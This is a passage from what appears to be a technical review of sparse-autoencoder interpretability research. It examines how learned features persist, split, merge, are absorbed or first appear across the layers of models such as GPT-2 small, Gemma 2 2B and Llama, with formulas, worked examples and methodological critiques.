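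However, a simpler method did equally well in the later layers and better in the early ones. It also skips a layer, but it uses the old dictionary's reconstruction of layer $l$ as the new stream, without any matching. Leaving out the rescaling from parameter folding, the two methods differ by

$$\hat{x}_{\mathrm{match}} - \hat{x}_{\mathrm{reuse}} = \sum_j f_j\,(d_{\pi(j)} - d_j) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}^{l+1} - b_{\mathrm{dec}}^{l}$$

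If every feature persisted exactly and every match were right, the sum would be zero. Good matches would therefore do about as well as reusing the old reconstruction, but so would many sets of matches that are partly wrong. For example, suppose two latents have perpendicular unit directions and activations of 10 and 1. The strong latent has a perfect match, and the weak one is matched with an unrelated direction perpendicular to both. Half of the matches are wrong, but they add a squared error of only 2 to a reconstruction with a squared length of 101, or about 2%.

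The test works mainly because the residual stream changes little from one layer to the next. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) found cosine similarities above 0.95 between adjacent layers in some late parts of the models it examined. When adjacent layers are this similar, almost any method that preserves the old reconstruction will do well.

In one experiment, Balagansky and colleagues moved only some latents to their new directions and left the rest with their old ones. Explained variance was generally higher when they moved only latents with small matching errors, so the error helps identify good matches.

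Balagansky and colleagues also compared five levels of sparsity between layers 20 and 21. Explained variance with matching was highest at an L0 of about 70, while the methods without matching had no such peak. They suggest that matching all the latents accurately becomes harder when more than 100 are active, and that the wrong matches then push the reconstruction in the wrong direction. A stronger test of the individual matches would be to scramble those of the weaker latents and see whether the result gets worse.

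### One dictionary for all layers

Using a single dictionary for all layers removes the need to match features between layers. Lawson and colleagues trained such dictionaries mainly on Pythia models, treating the vectors from different layers as separate training examples. In their main experiments, the dictionary had 64 latents for every dimension of the residual stream, with 32 active on each vector. It reconstructed the stream about as well as single-layer dictionaries.

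To measure how long a latent stays active, they turned its activations on one token into a distribution over layers:

$$P(L = l \mid t, j) = \frac{f_j(x_t^{l})}{\sum_{l'} f_j(x_t^{l'})}$$

Here $x_t^l$ is the stream for token $t$ at layer $l$. If latent $j$ is active at only one layer, the variance of $L$ is zero. With $J$ and $T$ standing for a randomly chosen latent and token, they computed two ratios:

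$$R_{\mathrm{all}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J)]}{\mathrm{Var}(L)}, \qquad R_{\mathrm{token}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J, T)]}{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J)]}$$

$R_{\mathrm{all}}$ is high if a typical latent is active at many layers over the whole sample. $R_{\mathrm{token}}$ is high if it is also active at many layers on the same token. Suppose a latent is active only at layer 2 on one token and only at layer 4 on another, with equal weight. The variance of its layer number is 1 over both tokens but 0 on each, so $R_{\mathrm{token}}$ is 0. If it were equally active at layers 2, 3 and 4 on both tokens, the variance would be 2/3 both overall and on each token, and $R_{\mathrm{token}}$ would be 1.

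Over 10 million tokens, $R_{\mathrm{all}}$ was between 54% and 88%, but $R_{\mathrm{token}}$ was only about 1% to 10%. A latent's spread over layers therefore comes mostly from being active at different layers on different tokens.

The number of layers a latent spans at a given $R_{\mathrm{token}}$ depends on the depth of the model, which may explain the apparent conflict with the five layers of similarity in Gemma. In a six-layer model like Pythia-70m, a latent spread evenly over all layers has a variance of 2.9. A latent equally active at two adjacent layers on each token has a variance of 0.25, about 9% of the variance for the even spread. In a 24-layer model like Pythia-1.4b, the even spread has a variance of about 48. A ratio of 10% then corresponds to seven or eight consecutive layers, and 1% to only two or three. The upper end of the range could therefore allow fairly long persistence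 in a deep model. Variance also doesn't distinguish continuous activity from activity at two distant layers with a gap between them.

$R_{\mathrm{all}}$ generally increased with model size, and residual streams at adjacent layers were also more alike in larger models. This suggests that larger models change their representations more gradually. However, $R_{\mathrm{all}}$ also rose with the number of latents in the dictionary, so it doesn't depend on the model alone. When Lawson and colleagues used the tuned lens to correct for the basis drifting between layers, $R_{\mathrm{all}}$ fell to between 37% and 41%, while $R_{\mathrm{token}}$ rose. With this correction, latents persisted across more layers on single tokens, but each was active over a narrower range of layers overall.

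### Reading from one layer and writing to eight

A crosscoder gives each latent a single activation for several layers, with a separate decoder direction for each layer. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four models, from GPT-2 small to Gemma 2 2B, and measured in two ways how many layers a latent spans. If $N_l$ is the length of the latent's decoder vector at layer $l$, and $S_l$ is the average relative change in its activation when they set the crosscoder's input from that layer to zero, the measures are

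$$c_{\mathrm{norm}} = \frac{\sum_l N_l}{\max_l N_l}, \qquad c_{\mathrm{func}} = \frac{\sum_l S_l}{\max_l S_l}$$

Both $c_{\mathrm{norm}}$ and $c_{\mathrm{func}}$ range from 1 (a single layer) to 8 (all layers equally). In standard crosscoders, $c_{\mathrm{norm}}$ averaged more than 7, but $c_{\mathrm{func}}$ averaged only about 2. Demou and colleagues conclude that most latents depend on only one or two layers and that the decoder norms don't show this.

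A low $c_{\mathrm{func}}$ doesn't show that the feature is missing from the other layers. If the stream encodes that a token is a digit at all eight layers, the encoder can read this from just one of them. One digit latent has a $c_{\mathrm{norm}}$ of 5.8 and a $c_{\mathrm{func}}$ of 1.0, which a persistent feature could produce. Long decoder vectors at every layer are better evidence that something related to the latent is present throughout, but they don't show that the stream carried it forward unchanged.

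Demou and colleagues then trained the dictionary with parameters shared across layers and with some layers randomly hidden from the encoder. Together, these changes roughly doubled the average $c_{\mathrm{func}}$ for the same model. The number of layers that a latent depends on is therefore partly determined by how the dictionary is trained.

### Larger models

The evidence from larger models is less direct. Balagansky and colleagues repeated the layer-skipping test on Llama-3.1-8B, where it has the same weakness. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) studied a Gemma model with 46 layers, using emotion concepts instead of SAE latents. It compared the matrix that describes the geometry of these concepts at each layer with the one at layer 31. The similarity was already about 0.89 in layers 0 to 11 and was 0.949 in the last five layers. The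 average length of the stream grew from about 940 to 42,900 across the model.

This suggests that the relations among concepts can remain fairly stable across a deep model. But if every direction rotated the same way between two layers, these relations would not change, while the decoder cosines would fall. Stable geometry can therefore occur with either a high or a low match rate for individual latents.

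## Splitting and merging with depth, compared with splitting by dictionary size

Many latents without a near-identical successor may have split or merged, which Balcells and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation for the features that disappear in GPT-2 small. Latents also split when one trains a wider dictionary on a single layer. These width splits can only reflect the dictionary, because both dictionaries are trained on the same activations. Dictionaries at adjacent layers are trained on different activations, so a split between them can reflect what the block computed, a new way of dividing the same information among latents, or both.

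### Splits by tokens and by direction

In terms of active tokens, a latent has split if several latents at the next layer are each active almost only on tokens where it was active, and together they cover most of those tokens. The earlier latent then has high necessity for each of the later ones, but its sufficiency for each is well below 1. Several latents have merged if one latent at the next layer is active wherever any of them was, and rarely anywhere else.

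The condition on coverage matters because a single narrower successor shows only that a feature has narrowed. The rest of the feature's tokens may have no latent.

Judged by decoder direction, a latent has split if several later latents have directions close to its own, and several earlier latents have merged if their directions are all close to that of one later latent. This criterion can't distinguish later latents that divide up the original latent's tokens from near-duplicates that are active on the same tokens.

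### An idealized split

In the idealized split of Suvorikova and colleagues, the children share the parent's direction and divide its active tokens between them. Each child's activation similarity to the parent is the square root of its share of the energy, so children with 75% and 25% of the energy have similarities of 0.87 and 0.50. Both are below a threshold of 0.95, so matching by activation similarity gives one disappearance and two appearances instead of a split. Matching by decoder cosine also misses the split, because the children's cosine similarity to the parent is 1, which counts as persistence.

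An activation-similarity threshold of 0.95 can't record a split into two children that are never active together, however they share the parent's energy. The squares of their similarities to the parent add up to at most 1, so the two similarities can't both exceed 0.71. If one child keeps more than about 90% of the energy, the parent seems to persist while a new feature appears beside it. Mergers have the same problem in reverse, and the 75/25 case would look like two disappearances and one appearance. Pearson correlation, which Balcells and colleagues used, gives nearly the same values when latents are rarely active. The large share of latents that appear or disappear in GPT-2 small therefore doesn't measure how many split or merged.

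### Specialization in GPT-2 small

The best-known example of a depth split involves the word "evidence". Latent 24349 at layer 2 is active on this word in court cases, scientific writing and discussions of economic causes. At layer 4, latent 8314 is active mainly on evidence in court. Balcells and colleagues found a similar pattern for "special". A layer 5 latent is active on the word in several contexts, while one at layer 7 is active on "Special" in the titles of law enforcement officials.

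According to *Analyzing how SAE features evolve across a forward pass*, the later "evidence" latents cover mutually exclusive contexts, as in the idealized split. Both examples come from communities in the necessity graph, which is well suited to finding narrower successors. But Balcells and colleagues don't report how much of the general latent's activity the specialized latents together cover, so the examples show specialization more clearly than a complete split.

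They also found that latents in the same layer and community had decoder cosines of at least 0.75. Suppose each specialized latent combines a shared direction with a private one, and all these directions are perpendicular to each other. A cosine of 0.75 between two such latents then means that each has a cosine of 0.87 with the shared direction. The general "evidence" direction may therefore still be present at layer 4 as a large part of each specialized latent.

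Even if the model has computed something new, the dictionary affects whether the result looks like a split. Suppose attention adds a "legal" direction to the word "evidence" in court reports. The next layer's dictionary could represent this with a general "evidence" latent and a "legal" latent, both active on the same token. "Evidence" would then persist, and "legal" would be new. The dictionary could instead have one latent for evidence in court and another for evidence elsewhere, in which case "evidence" would have split. The residual stream is the same in both cases, but the second dictionary needs one fewer active latent on each "evidence" token in a court report, so the sparsity penalty can favour it.

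Balcells and colleagues say they have no theory of how specialization occurs. They propose comparing the decoder directions of a general latent and a specialized one, then looking in the model's weights for the source of the difference.

### Approximate AND and OR

Some later latents have exactly two strong predecessors. The table lists the Estonia latent and three other examples from Balcells and colleagues, with shortened explanations. The relevant necessity or sufficiency is at least 0.999 in each case.

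| Relation | Earlier latents | Later latent |
|---|---|---|
| AND | The Baltic region; place names, especially Estonian ones | Estonia |
| AND | Animals, especially sheep; the word "Lamb" | Lamb |
| OR | Organizations with "Life" in their name; MetLife Stadium and Half-Life | The word "Life" |
| OR | Current status or ongoing actions; current states or occurrences | The word "currently" |

These relations become less reliable as the number of predecessors grows. If two earlier latents each have a necessity of 0.99, then when the later latent is active, both are active at least 98% of the time. With ten such latents, the lower bound for all ten being active falls to 90%.

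The OR examples look like mergers, and the "Life" example has a plausible explanation. Its two earlier latents come from layer 0, where the dictionary is applied to the residual stream before any attention. A token's vector there depends only on the token and its position, so the two latents can't use context to distinguish organizations from stadiums. GPT-2 uses different tokens for a word with and without a space before it, and "MetLife" and "Half-Life" both contain "Life" without the space. The layer 0 latents probably represent the two "Life" tokens, which share a latent at layer 1. The first block may have given the tokens a common direction, or the layer 1 dictionary may use one latent for two directions that were already similar.

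An apparent AND can also come from the dictionary alone. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* gives the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, with two active on every coloured shape. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, with only one active. Its "blue square" latent looks like an AND of "blue" and "square", although the model hasn't computed a conjunction.

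The latent's direction partly indicates which explanation is right. If "blue" and "square" have perpendicular unit directions $b$ and $s$, an equal combination has the direction $(b+s)/\sqrt{2}$. Its cosine with each is 0.71, and it lies entirely in the plane they span, so the block need not have added anything. If much of the Estonia latent's direction lay outside the plane of its two predecessors, even after correcting for the drifting basis, the latent would have to represent something more than their combination, which could be newly computed or a third feature from the previous layer.

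### Changing only the width

Width splitting often turns a general latent into more specific ones. Leask and colleagues recount an example involving base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A single base64 latent becomes three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

To study such changes, Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and also used two Gemma Scope dictionaries. Their method, SAE stitching, adds a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent supplies information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the smaller dictionary already represented much of the same information, which the combined dictionary now adds to the reconstruction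 twice.

In GPT-2, adding latents from the larger dictionary to the smaller one tended to reduce the error when their decoder cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Leask and colleagues call these novel latents and the others reconstruction latents. To avoid double counting, they replaced similar latents in the smaller dictionary with the reconstruction latents, one connected group at a time. They added the novel latents and then swapped these groups to move in steps from a width of 768 to 12,288. On average, both operations improved the reconstruction, but adding novel latents raised L0 while the swaps lowered it.

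Some reconstruction latents were close to several latents in the smaller dictionary, so widening a dictionary can combine latents as well as split them. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It split a latent for Einstein into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This result supports the view that large dictionaries contain combinations like "blue square", but it doesn't prove that the parts are the model's own basic units.

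In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found more stability. They studied two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and trained dictionaries with widths from 512 to 131,072. About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries of width 4,096 matched a direction in every larger dictionary with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

They also found general latents that split at intermediate widths and returned at larger ones. The table shows one example from Google's Gemini embedding model. For each width, it gives the share of texts with a given two-letter prefix that activate the latent for the prefix "a".

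| Width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In a dictionary of 2,048 latents, separate latents cover most of the "ab", "ap" and "as" cases. Each one's direction combines the general "a" direction with a direction for its specific prefix, so the general feature is still represented, but no single latent is active for all the "a" cases. In the largest dictionary, the general and specific features have separate latents.

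The dip in the general latent's coverage disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use as many active latents as the largest ones. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. The finding hasn't been established for residual streams, which they suggest testing next. If it holds there, a change in L0 between layers could produce a split even if the dictionaries have the same width. If L0 later changed in the opposite direction, the general latent could return even though the model had never removed the feature.

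### Absorption

A general latent can also fail to fire on a few seemingly arbitrary cases while still firing on most. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, trace this to hierarchical features, where the specific feature (such as the token " short") is never present without the general one (starting with S).

An experiment demonstrated the effect with four artificial features that had perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 was present in 25% of the examples and each of the others in 5%. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. When feature 1 occurred only together with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 did not activate on examples containing both, and the latent for feature 1 learned the sum of the two features' directions.

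The loss function explains why. If both features have strength 1, two separate latents with unit directions have a total activation of 2, while a single latent along their sum needs only $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41). The reconstruction is perfect either way, so the L1 penalty favours the single latent.

Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a layer 3 Gemma Scope dictionary with 16K latents and an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 is active on most tokens that start with S, but on " short", latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, is active instead. To find a direction for "starts with S", they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates. Latent 1085 has a cosine of only 0.12 with this direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But its activation on " short" is about five times latent 6510's usual activation, so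 it contributes a similar amount of the S direction.

They then tested whether the model uses this contribution by giving Gemma 2 2B a prompt that asks for a word's first letter and removing latents one at a time. On " short", removing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the correct answer. After they took the S direction out of latent 1085, removing the rest of it no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore still represented the first letter, although the general latent did not activate.

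To measure how common absorption is, they looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly while all the latents for the right letter were inactive. They counted a case as absorption if one other latent had a much larger effect than the rest and was at least slightly aligned with the probe. This probably underestimates absorption, since it misses cases where several latents share the general feature or where the general latent is weakened but still active. Absorption occurred in every dictionary they tested, including some for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries.

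They distinguish absorption from ordinary splitting, which is easier to interpret. At layer 0, for instance, one latent covers words that start with a lowercase "l" and another covers those that start with an uppercase "L". Together, the two predict the first letter clearly better than either does alone.

### What absorption does to matches between layers

Chanin and colleagues saw no clear pattern in absorption rates from layer to layer. Their measure stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has copied the first letter to the final token, and removing latents at the original word has little effect. Even if absorption is equally common in two layers, it can affect different tokens in each. If a general latent loses a random 10% of its tokens in one dictionary and an unrelated 10% in the next, and fires with constant strength on the rest, the two versions have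 an activation similarity of 0.9. A threshold of 0.95 would then miss the feature, even though it persisted perfectly in the model.

The idealized absorption model of Suvorikova and colleagues shows how different measures can give conflicting results. Only the second dictionary has absorption. The table assumes that the general and specific features' directions are perpendicular, that the features are equally strong where they overlap, and that the specific latent absorbs 20% of the general latent's energy.

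| First dictionary | Second dictionary | Decoder cosine | Activation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | General | 1 | 0.89 |
| General | Absorbing | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Specific | General | 0 | 0 |
| Specific | Absorbing | 0.71 | 1 |

With an activation threshold of 0.95, the specific feature persists and the general one disappears, while a decoder cosine threshold of 0.8 gives the opposite result. Both dictionaries reconstruct the same vectors.

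Differences in sparsity could make such changes systematic. Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter latents in sparser Gemma Scope dictionaries tend to miss more cases but give fewer false alarms. L0 dips sharply at layer 3 in the dictionaries that Balagansky and colleagues used, so first-letter latents might narrow at that layer and broaden again at layer 4 with no corresponding change in the model.

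### Matryoshka dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after the nested Russian dolls, change the training to protect general latents. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a set of nested dictionaries with sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$. Each consists of the first $m_i$ latents of the full dictionary and has to reconstruct the input without the others:

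$$\hat{x}^{(m_i)} = \sum_{j \le m_i} f_j(x)\,d_j + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The training loss includes the reconstruction errors of all these dictionaries. As *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) explains, this encourages early latents to represent general features and later ones to specialize, which reduces absorption.

For example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains the general "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent. The word " short" has both features, which are perpendicular and each have strength 1. If the general latent is active, the smallest dictionary has a squared error of 1 because it can't represent the "short" feature. If absorption turns the general latent off, the error rises to 2. This extra reconstruction loss can outweigh the gain in sparsity. An ordinary SAE has no such penalty because its full dictionary reconstructs the word perfectly either way.

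This protection requires a nested dictionary that includes the general latent but excludes the specific one. With fixed dictionary sizes, two latents between the same two boundaries are always included or excluded together, so one can still absorb the other. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* also tests randomly chosen sizes, which can put a boundary between two such latents in some training batches.

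Matryoshka training should make general latents easier to follow from layer to layer, but it doesn't coordinate separate dictionaries. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that this training doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels. A general latent could be in the smallest nested dictionary at layer 7 but outside the smallest one at layer 8, where a more specific latent could absorb some of its cases.

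### Separating new computation from a new dictionary

Three tests could help determine why a latent split between layers.

| Test | If the block computed the distinction | If only the dictionary changed |
|---|---|---|
| Train a linear probe at the earlier layer to tell the children's tokens apart | It does much worse than at the later layer | It does about as well as at the later layer |
| Train a wider dictionary at the earlier layer | It has no latents like the children | It has latents like the children |
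| Remove the output of the block in between | The children no longer distinguish their tokens | The children still distinguish their tokens |

For "evidence", the probe should use only tokens on which the general latent is active, because otherwise it could succeed just by detecting the word. Even then, success at the earlier layer doesn't rule out that the next block computes a more specific feature. The earlier stream might already represent legal texts in general, which would be enough for the probe to identify evidence in court. The difference in accuracy between the two layers is therefore more informative than the earlier layer's accuracy alone.

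If a wider dictionary contains the children, the distinction between them must already have been present in the earlier stream. Their absence is weaker evidence that the distinction was missing, because the wider dictionary may have used its additional latents for something else or divided the general latent differently.

The simplest way to remove the block is to encode the stream entering it with the next layer's dictionary. If the children are still active on the right tokens, the distinction didn't depend on the block. However, removing the block's output also changes the vector's length and average, which can push latents below their thresholds, so the comparison should include the latents' values before thresholding as well as whether they are active. Removing only the attention or MLP output can show which part of the block matters. The layer 2 and layer 4 "evidence" latents have two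 blocks between them, so this test would have to remove both.

Balcells and colleagues ran none of these three tests on their examples of specialization. They removed individual earlier latents, but this can affect a child latent whether the block computed the distinction or the next dictionary split an existing direction. They also searched the next layer's reconstruction error for features that had disappeared, but this can't show how the matched latents divided the information.

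Related experiments cover parts of the three tests. Chanin and colleagues used probes to show that a feature was still in the residual stream when its latent did not fire, but they compared probes and latents at the same layer. Leask and colleagues varied the dictionary width at layer 8 of GPT-2 small but did not compare the results with layer 9. Droste and colleagues encoded one layer's residual stream in Pythia-160M with and without the MLP output, but they were looking for joint effects, and a distinction between legal and scientific evidence probably depends on attention, which brings in information from the context.

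For Gemma 2 2B, the second test needs no new training because Gemma Scope has dictionaries of two widths at every layer. One could take latents that seem to split between layers 7 and 8 in the narrower dictionaries and look for their children in the wider dictionary at layer 7.

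## Where new features first appear

A latent that seems new because it has no match in the previous layer's dictionary can have three causes. The block between the two layers may have written a direction that the residual stream didn't contain before. It may have strengthened an existing direction enough to pass the latent's threshold. Or the block may have done neither, and the later dictionary has a latent for something the earlier dictionary left in its reconstruction error.

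### Separating the three events

The later latent's encoder offers a way to separate them. Let $\hat{x}^l$ be the earlier dictionary's reconstruction of the stream, $\varepsilon^l$ its error and $b(x^l)$ everything the next block adds. The stream at layer $l+1$ is the sum of these, so the encoder direction $e_k$ of the later latent reads

$$e_k \cdot x^{l+1} = e_k \cdot \hat{x}^l + e_k \cdot \varepsilon^l + e_k \cdot b(x^l)$$

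The latent is active if the total exceeds its threshold, adjusted for the encoder's bias. Suppose the adjusted threshold is 2.

| Event | From the old reconstruction | From the old error | From the block | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The block writes a new direction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| An existing direction passes the threshold | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| The later dictionary covers the old error | 0.2 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 2.6 |

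In the last row, the old stream would have activated the latent without the block's contribution. If most of the total came from the old reconstruction instead, the latent would be a new combination of things the earlier dictionary already represented, like the "blue square" latent.

In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the attention and MLP outputs of GPT-2 small and found an example of a newly written direction, a latent in the layer 1 attention output that is active on tokens inside square brackets. Its activation comes mainly from a layer 0 latent for the opening bracket, and on average 83.8% of that contribution passes through a single attention head. A latent for the closing bracket suppresses it through the same head. A word's embedding doesn't show whether the word is inside brackets,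 so the feature is new at that word, but attention produces it from information already in the stream at the bracket's position.

A latent can also become active because the whole residual stream has shifted. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) applies a dictionary from layer 8 of GPT-2 small to other layers without changing it. One latent is active on 1% to 3% of tokens at layer 8 but on 84% to 99% at layer 10. It is unlikely that nearly every token acquired the same specific feature in two layers. A dictionary trained at layer 10 could adjust its biases for such a shift, but the example shows activity alone is poor evidence of a new feature.

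A latent's value before thresholding is more informative than its value after. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, studied latents that stop activating on a noun when an adjective comes before it. They separated latents with values near zero from those with strongly negative values, and checked whether each had been active earlier in the network. The same approach could help classify features that seem to first appear after a given block. A value near zero before the block is consistent with the block writing a new direction, whereas a strongly negative value suggests that other features were suppressing the latent and that the block may have removed them.

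Reconstruction error is large enough to allow for the remaining explanation, especially in later layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16K latents on Gemma 2 2B and found that, on its task prompts, they left from 6% of the variance unexplained at layer 0 to 53% at layer 22. Two adjacent dictionaries that each miss so much could easily miss different features. Balcells and colleagues looked for vanished features in the next layer's error, but they didn't look for apparently new features in the previous layer's error.

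Matching features by decoder cosine also produces false births, where an existing feature looks new because its direction has rotated. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports that concept directions emerge gradually and rotate substantially before they settle. False births may therefore be most common while a concept is still forming.

### Classifying a latent's origin

*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* proposes a way to infer a latent's origin from decoder directions alone, using the same comparisons as the flow graphs. The method finds the latent's highest cosine similarity with any latent in each of three dictionaries, which cover the previous residual stream, the layer's MLP output and the layer's attention output. These three scores determine which of four classes the latent belongs to.

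| Residual score | MLP and attention scores | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Both low | Carried over |
| High | At least one high | Processed |
| Low | At least one high | Newborn |
| Low | Both low | Unexplained |

What counts as a high score varies from layer to layer, so some cases are ambiguous. Laptev and colleagues classify the particle-physics latent at layer 7 as "processed", but if its residual score of 0.30 counted as low, its close MLP match would make it "newborn".

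The classes also don't correspond exactly to the three events. A latent can look newborn because the MLP wrote a new direction, or because it strengthened one that the previous dictionary had left out. If the later dictionary only captures some of the previous dictionary's reconstruction error, all the scores may be low, which would leave the latent's origin unexplained.

Laptev and colleagues checked these scores with their co-activation test on web text, simple stories, mathematical text and Python code, using five random tokens from each of 250 samples per dataset. They grouped each active residual latent by which of its three best matches were also active, and called the group with no active match "From nowhere".

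They then tested whether the cosine scores differed between groups. Latents with only an active MLP match and latents with active MLP and attention matches had significantly different attention scores in every test, as expected. However, their residual scores also differed in 67% of tests and their MLP scores in 72%, even though the residual match is inactive and the MLP match is active in both groups. With about 70 active latents per token, each dataset would supply nearly 90,000 cases per layer, enough to make even small differences statistically significant. The tests therefore show that cosine similarity and co-activation are related, but not how often the scores correctly identify a latent's origin.

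The same latent can fall into different groups on different tokens. Latents with only an active attention match had a 45% chance of also appearing in the group with active residual and attention matches. "From nowhere" was the largest group in Gemma overall, and Laptev and colleagues attribute this to sporadic activations or matching errors. The lack of an active match is therefore weak evidence that a latent is a new feature.

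### The profile across layers

In Gemma 2 2B, the proportions of these groups fluctuate in layers 0 to 5 and are steadier in layers 6 to 15. The group with only an active MLP match is probably this test's best indication of new features. It rises at layer 18 and then shrinks, while the share of latents that the layer seems to pass on grows. Laptev and colleagues take this to mean that later layers form fewer new features than the middle ones.

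The Llama Scope dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B show a similar pattern, with phases at layers 0 to 8, 9 to 16 and 17 to 31. The early phase covers about the first quarter of both models. The late phase starts about halfway through Llama and roughly three-fifths of the way through Gemma.

The two models differ much more in the role of attention. Groups with active attention matches are rare in Gemma but common in Llama. Laptev and colleagues trained their own attention dictionaries for Gemma and suspect the training wasn't good enough, so they expect the Llama proportions to be more accurate. A poor attention dictionary can also inflate the "From nowhere" group, because a feature that attention wrote seems to have no source if the dictionary has no latent for it.

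The profile across layers can also depend on the type of residual dictionary. Cho and colleagues counted latents that respond to a single word and its variants. In the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, these latents were spread across the layers, with no more than 6% in any layer. In BatchTopK dictionaries, which limit the number of active latents across a batch of tokens, they were concentrated in later layers of the same model.

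### When concepts become detectable

A linear probe can test for a concept at every layer without matching latents across layers. However, *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) points out that the onset it finds is the depth at which a particular readout can recover the information, which is not necessarily where the information first appears. Treating the first layer above a threshold as the onset also introduces bias. For example, noise can push an early layer over the threshold, and a gradual increase may cross it long after the increase began.

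The layer at which a feature seems to appear can differ greatly depending on whether one measures its onset or its peak. In *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (2026), probes on Greek sentences detected sentence type above chance from the early layers, but their accuracy peaked in the middle layers. They detected it only at tokens after the clause boundary, because the earlier words didn't yet reveal the structure. The depth at which a feature appears therefore also depends on which token one examines.

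*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept's belief point as the layer where its average probe score rises most steeply. In Gemma 2 2B, this was layer 14 for truthfulness and layer 22 for toxicity. In Llama-3.2-1B, it was layer 1 for truthfulness and layer 14 for toxicity. Truthfulness came first in both models, but at very different depths. The score is a dot product with the residual stream, whose norm generally grows with depth. This growth could make the steepest rise come later even if the concept's share of the stream stayed the same.

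Palit and colleagues also used cross-layer transcoders to trace what produced the scores. Each transcoder latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The graphs for different prompts shared a core of features that the model starts using early and keeps using. When they removed the latents that contributed to the toxicity score but not to the predicted next token, the average score at layer 22 fell from 102.5 to 41.3. A late rise in a probe score can thus depend on many earlier features, so the concept may begin before the belief point.

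Studies of the dictionaries suggest that more abstract features appear later, at least up to the middle layers. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that the attention latents in layers 0 to 3 of GPT-2 small mostly concern single tokens and pairs of tokens. Latents for more complex grammatical structures appear from layer 4, and layers 7 and 8 have latents for reasoning, justification and relationships in time and distance. Latents in the late layers are more syntactic again. This broad description covers the most prominent latents at each layer, so it doesn't establish which layer any particular feature first appeared in.

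Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, tested whether latents from one depth are active at others. They trained small dictionaries of 512 latents, with one active at a time, on Pythia-12B's final-token vectors for multiple-choice questions at layers 0, 2, 10, 15 and 30. Latents from layers 10 and 15 were active mainly near their own layers, while those from layer 30 stayed active across the upper layers. Activity of latents from the earliest layers fell in the middle of the model but partly recovered near the end.

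A latent may stay inactive at another layer because its dictionary fits that layer badly, even if the concept is present there. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, the GPT-2 dictionary from layer 8 leaves 14% of the variance unexplained at its own layer, but 47% at layer 6 and 77% at layer 4. With only one active latent, a concept can also be present but go undetected because the latent for a stronger concept activates instead.

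Sawmya and colleagues also grouped latents by academic subject. Latents for physics, mathematics and law showed some activity from the first steps of training, while those for history, biology and chemistry stayed inactive for roughly 10,000 steps. This order during training does not imply that the subjects appear in the same order across layers.

### Do late layers create few new features?

The two studies count new latents differently, which could explain why the profiles from Gemma and Llama seem to conflict with the 80% turnover in the later layers of GPT-2 small. Balcells and colleagues count a latent as new if no earlier latent has a correlation of at least 0.95 with it. Laptev and colleagues count a latent as carried over if its nearest earlier latent is active on the same token, however low their cosine similarity. A latent that narrows from "evidence" to "evidence in court" would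 be new by the GPT-2 criterion but could easily count as carried over in Gemma.

Measurements of the stream give some support to the idea that late layers mostly adjust what is already there. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) used ten math problems to compare each layer's addition to the stream with the stream it joins in Llama 3.1 70B. The relative size of the additions drops sharply near the middle of the model and rises again only in the last few layers. The cosine between the addition and the stream also changes near the middle, from mostly negative to positive. They interpret negative values as erasing features, positive values as strengthening them, and values near zero as writing new ones.

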